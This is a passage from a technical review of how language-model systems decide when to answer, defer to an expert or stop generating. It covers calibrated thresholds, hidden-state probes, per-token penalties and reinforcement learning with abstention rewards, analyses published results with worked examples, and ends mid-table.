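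These guarantees also no longer hold when the source of the questions changes. The systems that Terven and colleagues tested had no such guarantee, but their results show how differently the two error rates can respond. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.65. The error rate among all questions is coverage multiplied by selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions.

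| Method | Dataset | Coverage | Errors among answers | Errors among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | TriviaQA | 40.2% | 23.0% | 9.2% |
| Calibrated filter | NQ-Open | 21.2% | 63.2% | 13.4% |
| Learned selector | TriviaQA | 40.9% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Learned selector | NQ-Open | 14.7% | 45.7% | 6.7% |

On the new questions, the selector's answers were almost three times as likely to be wrong, but the share of all questions it answered wrongly hardly changed because it answered far fewer. Someone monitoring only that share would have missed the problem, though the sharp fall in coverage could have been detected without grading any answers. If the selector had been as confident on the new questions as on the old ones, coverage would have stayed the same and both error rates would have risen.

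### What the fallback is really worth

Even a perfectly calibrated system needs the right r. If an expert is right 90% of the time and each referral costs 0.15, r is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. When a correct answer is worth $10 more than a wrong one, that cost is $1.50 of the expert's time.

The expert's accuracy has to be estimated too. With 100 graded expert answers, the standard error is 3 points, so the true r could well be 0.70. A mistake of this size usually has little effect on J. Using 0.75 instead of 0.70 changes the decision only on questions with p between the two values, and loses at most 0.05 on each. If 4% of the questions fall in that range, J drops by at most 0.002.

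It matters more if the expert is much better at some questions than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study classifiers that can pass a case to a person, such as a chest X-ray to a radiologist. They prove that the fewest errors result from passing on a case whenever the expert's chance of being right on it is at least as high as the classifier's. Their framework also allows a cost that varies by case. Subtracting that cost from the expert's chance of being right on question x gives a fallback reward r(x). As in the question-dependent version of Chow's rule, the system should answer when

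p(x) > r(x)

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that when there are several experts and no costs, the best policy is to follow whichever is most likely to be right on each case, the classifier or one of the experts.

The same comparison applies to cascades, in which a small model goes first and a larger one takes over some of the questions. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single threshold on the small model's true probability of being correct, p(x), traces the best curve provided that sorting the questions by p(x) gives the same order as sorting them by p(x) minus the larger model's probability of being correct. This condition holds if the larger model's accuracy is constant, or if it drops on the same questions as the small model's but by less. It may not hold if the larger model is a specialist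 that is excellent on some subjects and poor on others. Questions with unreliable answer keys can also break it, because the small model's confidence is low on them but the larger model can do no better.

Suppose the expert in the four-group example is right half the time on the 20 questions in the 0.40 group, where the available sources conflict, and always right on the other questions. The expert's average accuracy is still 90%, and the average r is still 0.75.

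| Questions | Model's chance of being correct | Expert's chance of being correct | r(x) at a cost of 0.15 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | answer |
| 30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 | refer |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | answer |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | refer |

The best policy answers the 0.40 group and refers the 0.70 group, which no single threshold on p can do. It refers 40 questions, and the model and expert together get 86 of the 100 right. A threshold on p that also refers 40 questions would refer the last two groups and 10 questions from the 0.70 group, and the model and expert would get 82 right. So the single threshold gives a worse frontier, even though the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

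Measuring the expert's accuracy only on referred questions can lead to a threshold that lowers the average reward. A threshold of 0.75 refers all but the 40 easiest questions and gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the best policy. The expert is right on 83% of those 60 referrals, which suggests lowering r to 0.68. The system would then answer the 0.70 group itself, where the expert is always right, and the average reward would fall to 0.745. The threshold should instead depend on the expert's accuracy on questions near it. A practical way to measure this is to send the expert a random sample of questions at every level of model confidence and compare the expert's accuracy with the model's at each level.

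Questions with the same p can still differ in r(x), and the system usually can't consult the fallback before deciding whether to use it. Jitkrittum and colleagues train another model to predict, from the question alone, how much the fallback would help. They report that this works considerably better than a confidence threshold when the fallback is a specialist, the labels are noisy, or the test data differ from the training data.

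### The limits of one shared threshold

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, found a related limit in typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. A company might use one to route customer enquiries, with "Other" as the fallback. The researchers turned each input into four requests. Two listed the correct category, and two left it out, so that the fallback was correct. The two requests in each pair stated the rule for using the fallback in different but logically equivalent ways.

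On TREC50, a set of 500 questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, the 4-billion-parameter model Intern-Decision chose the fallback in only 22.6% of the cases that required it under one of the two wordings. Xie and colleagues then selected the fallback whenever its score was close enough to that of the best regular option. They chose the threshold on separate data. This raised the figure to 75.6%, but it also raised the rate of unnecessary fallbacks from 1.4% to 20.6%.

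With that threshold, the model handled all four requests correctly for 200 of the 500 questions. The best possible shared threshold would have raised this to 205, so more data for choosing it would have gained at most five questions. A separate threshold for each question could have raised the number to 359. This is an upper bound, because finding those thresholds requires the correct answers, but the gap between 205 and 359 shows that many questions needed incompatible thresholds.

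Thresholds that Xie and colleagues set to keep unnecessary fallbacks below 5% also transferred poorly. On other datasets, the rate of unnecessary fallbacks exceeded 5% in 19 of 48 comparisons and reached 17.4% in the worst. These tests measure how well a rule is followed, and the fallback is either right or wrong, so they don't show how much ordinary question answering would gain from a question-dependent r.

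Xie and colleagues tested whether models can apply almost exactly the rule p(x) > r(x). They gave four models the estimated accuracy of a fast system and a slow one, along with the cost of the slow one, and asked which to use. They posed each of 128 questions twice, changing the weight on cost so that the fast system was the right choice one time and the slow system the other. No model got both choices right for any question. When the prompt included the calculated net value of each option, two of the four models got both choices right for every question. A developer who has estimates of p(x) and r(x) should therefore compare them in ordinary code rather than ask the model to do it.

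## Stopping partway through an answer

A filter on finished answers can't act until the model has written them, which may take thousands of tokens if the model reasons step by step. Wrong reasoning also tends to run longer than correct reasoning. Declining based on the question alone avoids generating this text, but it may be hard to predict from the question where the model will go wrong. Davidov and colleagues let the system decide after every token whether to continue, so it can stop as soon as an answer looks unlikely to be correct.

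### The value of a partial answer

They add an abstention token to the model's vocabulary. Generating this token ends the answer and gives a reward of r. A finished answer receives the usual reward of 1 or 0, and no other token gives any reward. Their theory also allows a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is common in reinforcement learning, but they don't use one in their experiments.

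With these payoffs, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the finished answer will be correct if the model keeps writing as it normally does. In an example from conference slides by Davidov and colleagues, the question is "What is half of 24?" and the value at one point in the answer is 0.83. The next token is either a division sign, with probability 0.82, which raises the value to 0.95, or a multiplication sign, with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.27. The value before a token is always the average of the possible values after it, weighted by each token's probability: 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83.

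The system abstains as soon as the value falls below r. With r at 0.5, it stops after the multiplication sign and receives a reward of 0.5 instead of continuing with a 27% chance of being right. Even if it never stops anywhere else, its average reward from this point rises from 0.83 to 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.87.

### What the rule guarantees

Davidov and colleagues prove that if the system knows the true value at every token, the rule's J is at least r and at least the accuracy of always answering. J is strictly higher than that accuracy if the value can ever fall below r, because each stop replaces a chance of success below r with r. The rule also does at least as well as checking the value only once, before the first token.

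A single check after a fixed number of tokens is harder to beat, because some attempts that the rule has already stopped might have recovered by then. The guarantee is

J of the rule ≥ J of the single check − recovery term

The recovery term covers attempts that the rule stopped before the check but whose value would have risen back above r by then. It is the sum of how far above r each would have been at the check, divided by the number of all attempts. The term is zero if attempts with a low value never recover by the check.

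According to the slides, "dynamic beats every fixed position", and Davidov and colleagues also write in their lay summary that the rule provably beats fixed-time alternatives. The proof supports this only when there is no recovery, but some recovery almost always occurs late in an answer. After the multiplication sign, 27% of attempts still end correctly, so by the time the answer is complete, the probability of being correct has risen from 0.27 to 1 for those attempts.

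Another result limits how much the rule can gain over always answering. A stop gains r minus the value at that moment. Unless the system stops before writing anything, the value was at least r one token earlier, so the gain can't exceed the drop caused by a single token. If L is the largest such drop and α₁ is the share of questions declined before the first token, the total gain is at most α₁r + (α − α₁)L. Since no stop can gain more than r, the bound is informative only if L is smaller than r. In the slides' example, a single sign lowers the value by 0.56, so L may often be too large for the bound to be informative.

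### When stopping early loses reward

J counts correct answers and abstentions but not tokens, so writing more text doesn't in itself lower J, and the system can still abstain later. The following example uses the paper's definitions but isn't from the paper.

Half of the questions start at a value of 0.5. Partway through the answer, the model is equally likely to find the right approach, which raises the value to 1, or to go wrong, which lowers it to 0. The other half stay at 0.7 until the answer is complete.

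| r | Policy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | stop as soon as the value is below r | 75% | 80% | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | stop as soon as the value is below r | 50% | 70% | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | wait until the values diverge, then apply the same test | 75% | 80% | 0.75 |

At r = 0.4, the rule stops only the attempts that have fallen to 0. At r = 0.6, it stops every attempt that starts at 0.5, including those that would have reached 1. Raising r therefore lowers selective accuracy from 80% to 70%. J also falls, although a higher r should never lower J in a well-run system.

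At r = 0.6, waiting earns 0.75, which is 0.10 more than stopping at once. This gap equals the recovery term. Stopping at once earns r instead of 1 on the quarter of all attempts that would have recovered, which loses 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.10.

The earlier proof that selective accuracy can't fall as r rises doesn't apply here, because it assumes the best policy at each r. This rule isn't the best policy, because it compares r with the chance of success if the model has to finish, and the model can instead continue and abstain later. For example, when r is 0.6 and the current value is 0.5, continuing leads to a correct answer worth 1 half the time and to an abstention worth 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.80. The system should compare that average with r.

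More generally, every unfinished answer is worth at least r under the rule, as Davidov and colleagues prove in their first lemma. Writing one more token therefore can't lower the expected reward unless it ends the answer. They also show that the best policy abstains only if continuing is worth less than r. In an appendix, they argue that their rule meets this condition, but they set the value after continuing to zero, as if the system had already abstained. In the example above, the rule breaks the condition once the option of abstaining later is counted.

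With perfect knowledge of which answers are wrong and no penalty for using tokens, the best policy would complete every answer and withhold the wrong ones. Its expected reward is A + (1 − A)r, where A is the model's accuracy without abstaining and r is the reward for abstaining. A rule that stops early can match this only if every attempt it stops was certain to fail.

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal in one setting, where the underlying model is already the best possible at answering. The rule never stops such a model partway through an answer, because the model always writes a completion with the highest available reward and the value therefore never changes during generation. If a correct answer is possible, the model writes one, so the value is 1 from the start and the rule never stops it. If none is possible, the value is 0 and the rule stops the model before the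 first token.

Under this rule, raising r never raises coverage, because an attempt stopped at one value of r is also stopped at any higher value. The effect on selective accuracy is not certain. The statement that a lower r gives higher selective accuracy appears twice in the paper and is true of the example between r = 0.4 and r = 0.6. It is probably a slip, because in the paper's experiments selective accuracy on one set of problems rises from 92% at 10% abstention to 99% at 90% abstention.

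### Learning the value from hidden states

A real system has to estimate the value. Davidov and colleagues do this with a probe, a two-layer network with roughly 10,000 parameters. After each token, the probe reads the language model's final hidden state, which is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The language model stays unchanged.

To train the probe, they let the model finish many answers and grade only the final results. They label every position in an answer 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which is smallest when the estimate matches the observed frequency. If the probe receives nearly the same input for 100 partial answers and 30 of them end correctly, the best estimate for each is 0.3. They prove that minimising this loss recovers the true value if the probe can represent it.

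A single estimate below the threshold stops an attempt, so the threshold for a chosen abstention rate depends on the lowest estimate in each attempt. For 90% abstention, the threshold is the 90th percentile of these lowest estimates.

### Results on mathematics problems

The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, they were right 88% and 87% of the time without abstaining. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, they were right 43% and 16% of the time.

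Davidov and colleagues compared their rule with three other ways of deciding whether to abstain: training a probe for a single position, asking the model whether it could answer the question correctly, and fine-tuning the model to choose between abstaining and answering. They applied each method either before the first token or at one fixed point, after 20 tokens on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench at 90% abstention, averaged over five random seeds.

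| Model | No abstention | Best method before the first token | Best method at the fixed point | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The dynamic rule had the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate, for both models and both sets of problems. At equal coverage, higher selective accuracy also means a higher J at every r, though the difference is small with so few answers. For Phi-3 in the table, the difference is 0.10 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.03.

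The five seeds show how much the results vary when the probe is retrained, but not how much they would vary with other questions. At 90% abstention, each figure is calculated from a tenth of the test questions. If that were 50 answers, the standard error of the 64% figure would be about 7 percentage points.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a score applied to finished answers. When the dynamic rule releases an answer, the probe has checked all of it, while the other methods used at most its first 100 tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from using the whole answer, which a filter on finished answers could also do. Such a filter would save no tokens, but testing it would show how much early stopping reduces accuracy.

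The single-position probes may also have had too little training, since they learned from one position in each attempt while the dynamic probe learned from all of them. On GSM8K at 70% abstention, the best method at the fixed point was right on 87.1% of its answers for Phi-3 and 88.5% for Qwen, barely better than answering everything. The dynamic rule reached 97.5% and 99.0%. At abstention rates of 60% to 80%, half of its stops came within the first 9 to 14 tokens, before the fixed check at token 20. Since those earlier tokens held so much useful information, token 20 probably holds more than the fixed-point results suggest. Using the dynamic probe for a single check at token 20 would separate the effect of training from the effect of timing.

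A probe that stops an answer this early may be detecting hard questions rather than attempts that are going wrong. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed an earlier probe experiment and found that, after four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. For separating right from wrong attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. In a separate test on two small models, Bulut predicted success from features of the question alone with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so the test can't rule out a moderate benefit.

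Recognising hard questions is still useful for abstaining. But if early estimates reflect only a question's difficulty, a good predictor that reads just the question would be as accurate and would save more tokens. Davidov and colleagues could test this by sampling several attempts at each question and checking whether the probe ranks the correct attempts above the incorrect ones.

### Token savings, transfer and toxicity

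Declining before the first token saves the whole answer. At 10% abstention, the dynamic rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as declining at the start, and at 90% abstention it saved 92% to 95% as many. The slides shorten this to "up to 95% token savings", which readers could mistake for a share of all the tokens the model would have written. On average, the rule stopped within the first half of an attempt even at 10% abstention, and within the first 15% at 90%.

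Some of the text saved by stopping early would have led to correct answers. On GSM8K, Qwen gets 88 of 100 questions right if it answers them all. At 90% abstention, it answers 10 and gets about 9.9 right, so about 78 of the 90 attempts it stops would have been correct. Stopping them makes sense only if the user has a very good fallback.

A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but the transferred probe still did better than all the other methods. Within one set of problems, the threshold was easy to set, and the abstention rate on new questions was on average within 1.2 percentage points of the target. Adding random noise to the estimates gradually lowered accuracy, more so on OlympiadBench than on GSM8K. In every case the rule remained better than answering every question.

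Davidov and colleagues also tried the method on toxic language. They gave Qwen 500 sentence openings to complete, had the language model Claude judge whether each result was toxic, and trained the probe on those labels. On 500 other openings, none of the completions released at 30% abstention was toxic. The best alternative, asking the model itself, needed 60% abstention to release no toxic completions. Since only about 350 completions were released at 30% abstention, the true rate of toxic ones could still be as high as 0.9%. The test also didn't measure the quality of the completions, and Qwen is an unusual choice for the task because the model used was specialised in mathematics.

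### From a threshold to an effective fallback reward

The effective r is the true probability of success at the point where the rule stops an attempt. It can differ from the threshold because the probe's estimates were miscalibrated. Davidov and colleagues estimate it from attempts that the model has finished, where the outcome is known even if the rule would have stopped the attempt.

They use isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and three equally large groups of attempts stop at estimates of about 0.30, 0.35 and 0.39. If 20%, 60% and 50% of them, respectively, would have ended correctly, the rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method assigns both groups their average, 55%. The effective r is then 0.55. With 50% abstention and a selective accuracy of 90%, J is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725.

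After this conversion, the dynamic rule had a higher J than every other method at the same effective r. The conversion is imperfect because Davidov and colleagues fit a separate function for each abstention rate, so the effective r isn't guaranteed to rise with the threshold. They also drop the points where the effective r is exactly 1, because these probably reflect small samples.

The effective r isn't necessarily the fallback reward for which that threshold is best. In the example with values of 0.5 and 0.7, a user with r = 0.6 gets 0.65 with a threshold of 0.6 and 0.75 with a threshold of 0.5, because the lower threshold lets the system wait. A user who knows r can avoid this by replaying finished, graded attempts at every threshold and keeping the threshold with the highest J. This also corrects for miscalibration and doesn't require generating new text, though the user should confirm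 the result on separate attempts.

### Putting a price on tokens

Stopping early is worthwhile if each token lowers the reward. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) set the reward to the accuracy of the answer minus λ for each token, so λ now penalizes tokens instead of errors. After each paragraph of reasoning, their system either makes the model answer or lets it continue. To train it, they cut finished reasoning short after every paragraph and graded the answer the model gave at that point. The system shortened reasoning by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

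A system that stops reasoning to answer faces the same difficulty as one that stops to abstain. Ehab and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold on the chance of being correct can do arbitrarily worse than the best rule, even if the system knows that chance exactly. Two partial answers may be equally likely to be correct now while only one would benefit from more reasoning.

Adding abstention to their comparison gives the system three choices at each step: abstain and earn r, answer now for an expected reward equal to its current chance of being correct, or continue. Continuing is worth the average value of the best choice at the next step, minus the penalty for the tokens generated in between.

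In the example at r = 0.6, continuing from a value of 0.5 is worth 0.80 minus the penalty for the tokens needed to reach the point where the values diverge. If that takes 1,000 tokens, stopping early is better only when λ, the penalty per token, is above 0.0002. Ehab and colleagues trained one model with λ up to 0.0001, at which continuing would still be better. A user can calculate λ by dividing the cost of a token by how much more a correct answer is worth than a wrong one. If that difference is $1 and a million tokens cost $10, λ is 0.00001 and the penalty for 1,000 tokens is only 0.01.

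A per-token penalty λ also lowers the threshold as the answer nears completion. If we ignore the option of abstaining later, the system should stop when the value is below r plus λ times the expected number of remaining tokens. With r = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.70 when 2,000 tokens remain and 0.52 when 200 remain. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r vary during an answer, because a nearly solved question is worth finishing even at moderate confidence, but a per-token penalty has this effect with r fixed.

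Other recent work includes such a penalty. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses the same reward as Ehab and colleagues, and notes that training the whole stopping system on it ties what the system learns to one penalty value. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) adds a penalty for each round in which a model revises its work. In its main use case, the system keeps the best program found so far, so another round never makes the retained program worse, and without the penalty there would be no reason to stop before the limit.

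Early stopping loses more correct answers when attempts often recover from errors. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, late in a long attempt, further reasoning is unlikely to reverse an earlier error. That supports stopping late, but not necessarily stopping after a dozen tokens. Bulut examined 148 cases in which one to three of four attempts had succeeded. After eight attempts each, 55 still had between three and five successes. Questions with a middling chance of success are therefore common enough that stopping early on them discards many correct answers.

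*BAGEN* (2026) measured the loss for agents, models that carry out tasks over several turns. It stopped a run whenever the model predicted that the task was infeasible. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) also stops when a question looks unsolvable within the token budget, and uses graded examples to keep the error rate within a limit the user sets.

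In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the rule of Davidov and colleagues as a baseline for their own method. With Qwen3-4B on the olympiad problems in Omni-Math, the rule reduced the average length of reasoning from 8,600 to 5,400 tokens and accuracy from 54.5% to 41.4%. These accuracy figures are shares of all questions, with abstentions counted as failures, so selective accuracy may well have risen.

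Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on r and on λ, the penalty per token. Per question, the rule lost 0.131 correct answers and saved 3,200 tokens, which are worth 0.032 if λ is 0.00001. The reward for abstaining has to make up the remaining 0.099. If the system abstained on 30% of the questions, r would need to be above 0.33.

The results outside mathematics were much worse. Average accuracy on three tests of science and logical reasoning fell from 38.8% to 13.9% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Zhou and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across all the tests, so the threshold may have been too high for the new questions. They were also promoting a competing method and may have tuned this one less carefully. Still, the drop suggests the easy transfer between two sets of mathematics problems doesn't extend to other subjects, and a user should check the threshold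 again on each new kind of question.

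## Training separate models at different rewards

Abstention training uses reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining. Unlike a filter or a stopping rule, it changes the answering model itself. The model responds to questions, a grader scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, including "I don't know" when it scores well.

### How the reward enters training

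TruthRL (Wei and colleagues) gives a correct answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Its training algorithm, GRPO, makes responses more likely when they score above their group's average. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. If both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely.

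Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as discouraging abstention, but that isn't quite right. Suppose a group has C correct answers and W wrong ones, and each wrong answer loses λ. An abstention, which earns 0, is below the group's average only if C is greater than λW, or equivalently if

C/(C + W) > λ/(1 + λ)

This is the usual answering threshold, applied to the share of attempts in the group that were correct. At λ = 1, training still encourages abstention when a group has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The estimate is rough because the experiments below used only five to eight responses per question.

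After training, the threshold is part of the model, so tracing a frontier takes a separate run for every reward.

### Penalties from 0 to 20

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained several such families of models. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation and set the threshold through the error penalty λ. Their first test used puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles at six values of λ.

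The model trained at λ = 0 got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. At λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong, although the paper reports an error rate below 2%. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At λ = 10, the model abstained on about a third of the puzzles, and more than 99% of its answers were correct.

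At λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. This was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to a high penalty. The λ = 10 model's accuracy when it answered was well above the λ = 20 threshold of 0.95, and that model would have earned 0.559 per puzzle at λ = 20, compared with 0 for abstaining on everything. The λ = 10 run came close to the same result. About a quarter of the way through training, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by the end it abstained on only about 10%.

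The second test used the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The last column of the table shows what share of each model's additional abstentions, compared with the model in the row above, replaced correct answers. This share is based on the net changes in correct and wrong answers.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Accuracy of the answers given up |
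|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 88% |

When the penalty λ rises, an exact optimiser would give up answers whose accuracy lies between the old threshold and the new one. Three of the four steps fit this pattern. In the step from λ = 1 to λ = 2, the model instead gave up answers that were 90% accurate, but these were only 2% of the responses, so chance could explain the exception. The step from λ = 5 to λ = 10 removes 19 percentage points of correct answers and 2.5 points of errors, which increases the total reward at a penalty of 10.

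The λ = 1 model also tended to abstain on harder problems. The λ = 0 model solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 34% of those that the λ = 1 model usually declined.

On multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-1.7B's coverage fell from 100% with no penalty (λ = 0) to 54%, 21% and 7% at λ = 1, 2 and 5, while selective accuracy rose from 50% to 87%. At λ = 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions. Abstaining on nearly every question may have been right here, unlike on the puzzles, because none of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy required at that penalty. The five runs took 138 GPU-hours in total.

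### Scoring each model under every penalty

If training works, the model trained at a given penalty should score highest under that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by scoring every MATH model under all five penalties. Each score is the share of correct answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones.

| Trained at | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
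| λ = 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| λ = 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The matching model has the highest score in three of the five columns. In the other two it trails by 0.004 and 0.010, each equivalent to about five wrong answers on the 2,538 problems. The λ = 0 model scores below 0 at a penalty of 10, so a user with that penalty would do better with a model that declined every problem. The table slightly favours the matching models because the researchers used the same problems to choose which checkpoint of each run to keep.

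The models trained at 1, 2 and 5 are nearly interchangeable. A user with a penalty of 2 could run any of them and lose at most 0.024.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on all five penalties, choosing one at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points with the stated penalty, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty, 3.6. Optimising for that average is the best strategy for a model that does not use the stated penalty, and training had moved this model only slightly beyond that strategy.

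The comparison also included RLCR, which trains one model to state a confidence with each answer. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. Varying the confidence below which the model abstains then gives a whole accuracy-coverage curve from one training run. The separate models earned 0.015 to 0.044 more reward than RLCR's model at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, and 0.186 more at 10. Part of the gap at 10 comes from miscalibration. At that penalty, RLCR's model would have earned 0.229 with a threshold of 0.83, compared with 0.167 at the theoretically correct 0.91. Tuning the threshold on graded answers would have closed about a third of the gap.

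### Asking the most cautious model first

A family of models can also work as a cascade. The λ = 10 model receives every problem, and any problem it declines goes to the λ = 5 model, then to the next, until one of them answers. On MATH, the first model declines 34% of the problems, so a cascade of two models uses 1.34 queries per problem on average.

| Models in order | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries |
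|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 |

A majority vote over 16 responses from the λ = 0 model gives 91.1% correct, and the full cascade comes close to that with a tenth of the queries. On the logic puzzles, the cascade solved 88.1% with 2.2 queries on average.

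However, each cascade does little better than its last model alone. The λ = 5 model gets 81.8% right and 5.2% wrong with a single query, almost the same as the two-model cascade. Even the full cascade gets only 1.5 percentage points more right than the λ = 0 model.

Retrying a single model works at least as well as the five-model cascade. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the λ = 1 model retry each problem it declined, up to 16 attempts in all, it got 90.3% right with 1.43 queries on average. This gave more correct answers than the cascade, with fewer errors and fewer queries, and took one training run instead of five. On the puzzles, up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model from 77.5% to 92.5% correct, while errors rose from about 3% to 7%. Many of its abstentions must therefore have come from an unlucky line of reasoning on puzzles it could solve.

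### A sweep that barely moved coverage

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they varied the abstention reward in TruthRL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions from memory, with the reward for abstaining set to −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 or 0. At −1, the same reward as for an error, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further changed coverage only a little, and not always in the expected direction.

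A reward of −0.9 implies a threshold of 0.05, so an exact optimiser would decline only the questions it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Some obscure questions are that hard, but probably fewer than the models declined. With a reward of 0, the trained model declined 80% of the PopQA questions, and the starting model had answered 8% of those correctly. On the other two datasets, the starting model had answered 13% to 14% of the declined questions correctly. If the −0.9 models declined similar questions, they would have earned more reward by answering all of them.

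The main experiments used abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which raised the threshold for answering from 0.25 to 0.75. Coverage still varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased. Of the nine models trained with a reward of 0.5, six were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered, so they would have scored higher under that reward by always abstaining.

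Wei and colleagues had tried the same three rewards with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents. Abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Changing the reward in TruthRL can therefore change how often a model abstains, at least in some settings.

### Multiple-choice and open questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used the same rewards for correct and wrong answers. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

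| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a rate of 16% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, but the overall trend is still clear. The stronger model's abstention rate changes gradually with the reward, while the weaker model, Granite, switches from never abstaining to always abstaining. Granite lost little by always abstaining. It earns 0.30 per question at that reward, and the Granite model trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned only 0.32.

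On open-ended MATH problems, the reward had no effect on abstention. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, with eight responses per problem, only about one problem in 400 would produce an abstention for training to reinforce. The trained model solved 66% of the problems and never abstained.

Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues then used worked examples to teach Granite to abstain, giving "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had got wrong. Abstention on MATH then rose from 5% at an abstention reward of −0.95 to 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0. But this preparation also made the model perform much worse. At an abstention reward of −0.25, it earned −0.22 per problem, compared with 0.32 for the model that never abstained.

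### Why the sweeps disagree

| Experiment | Task | Abstention before reward training | Divides by the standard deviation? | Effect of raising the reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | logic puzzles | low | no | gradual, then total abstention |
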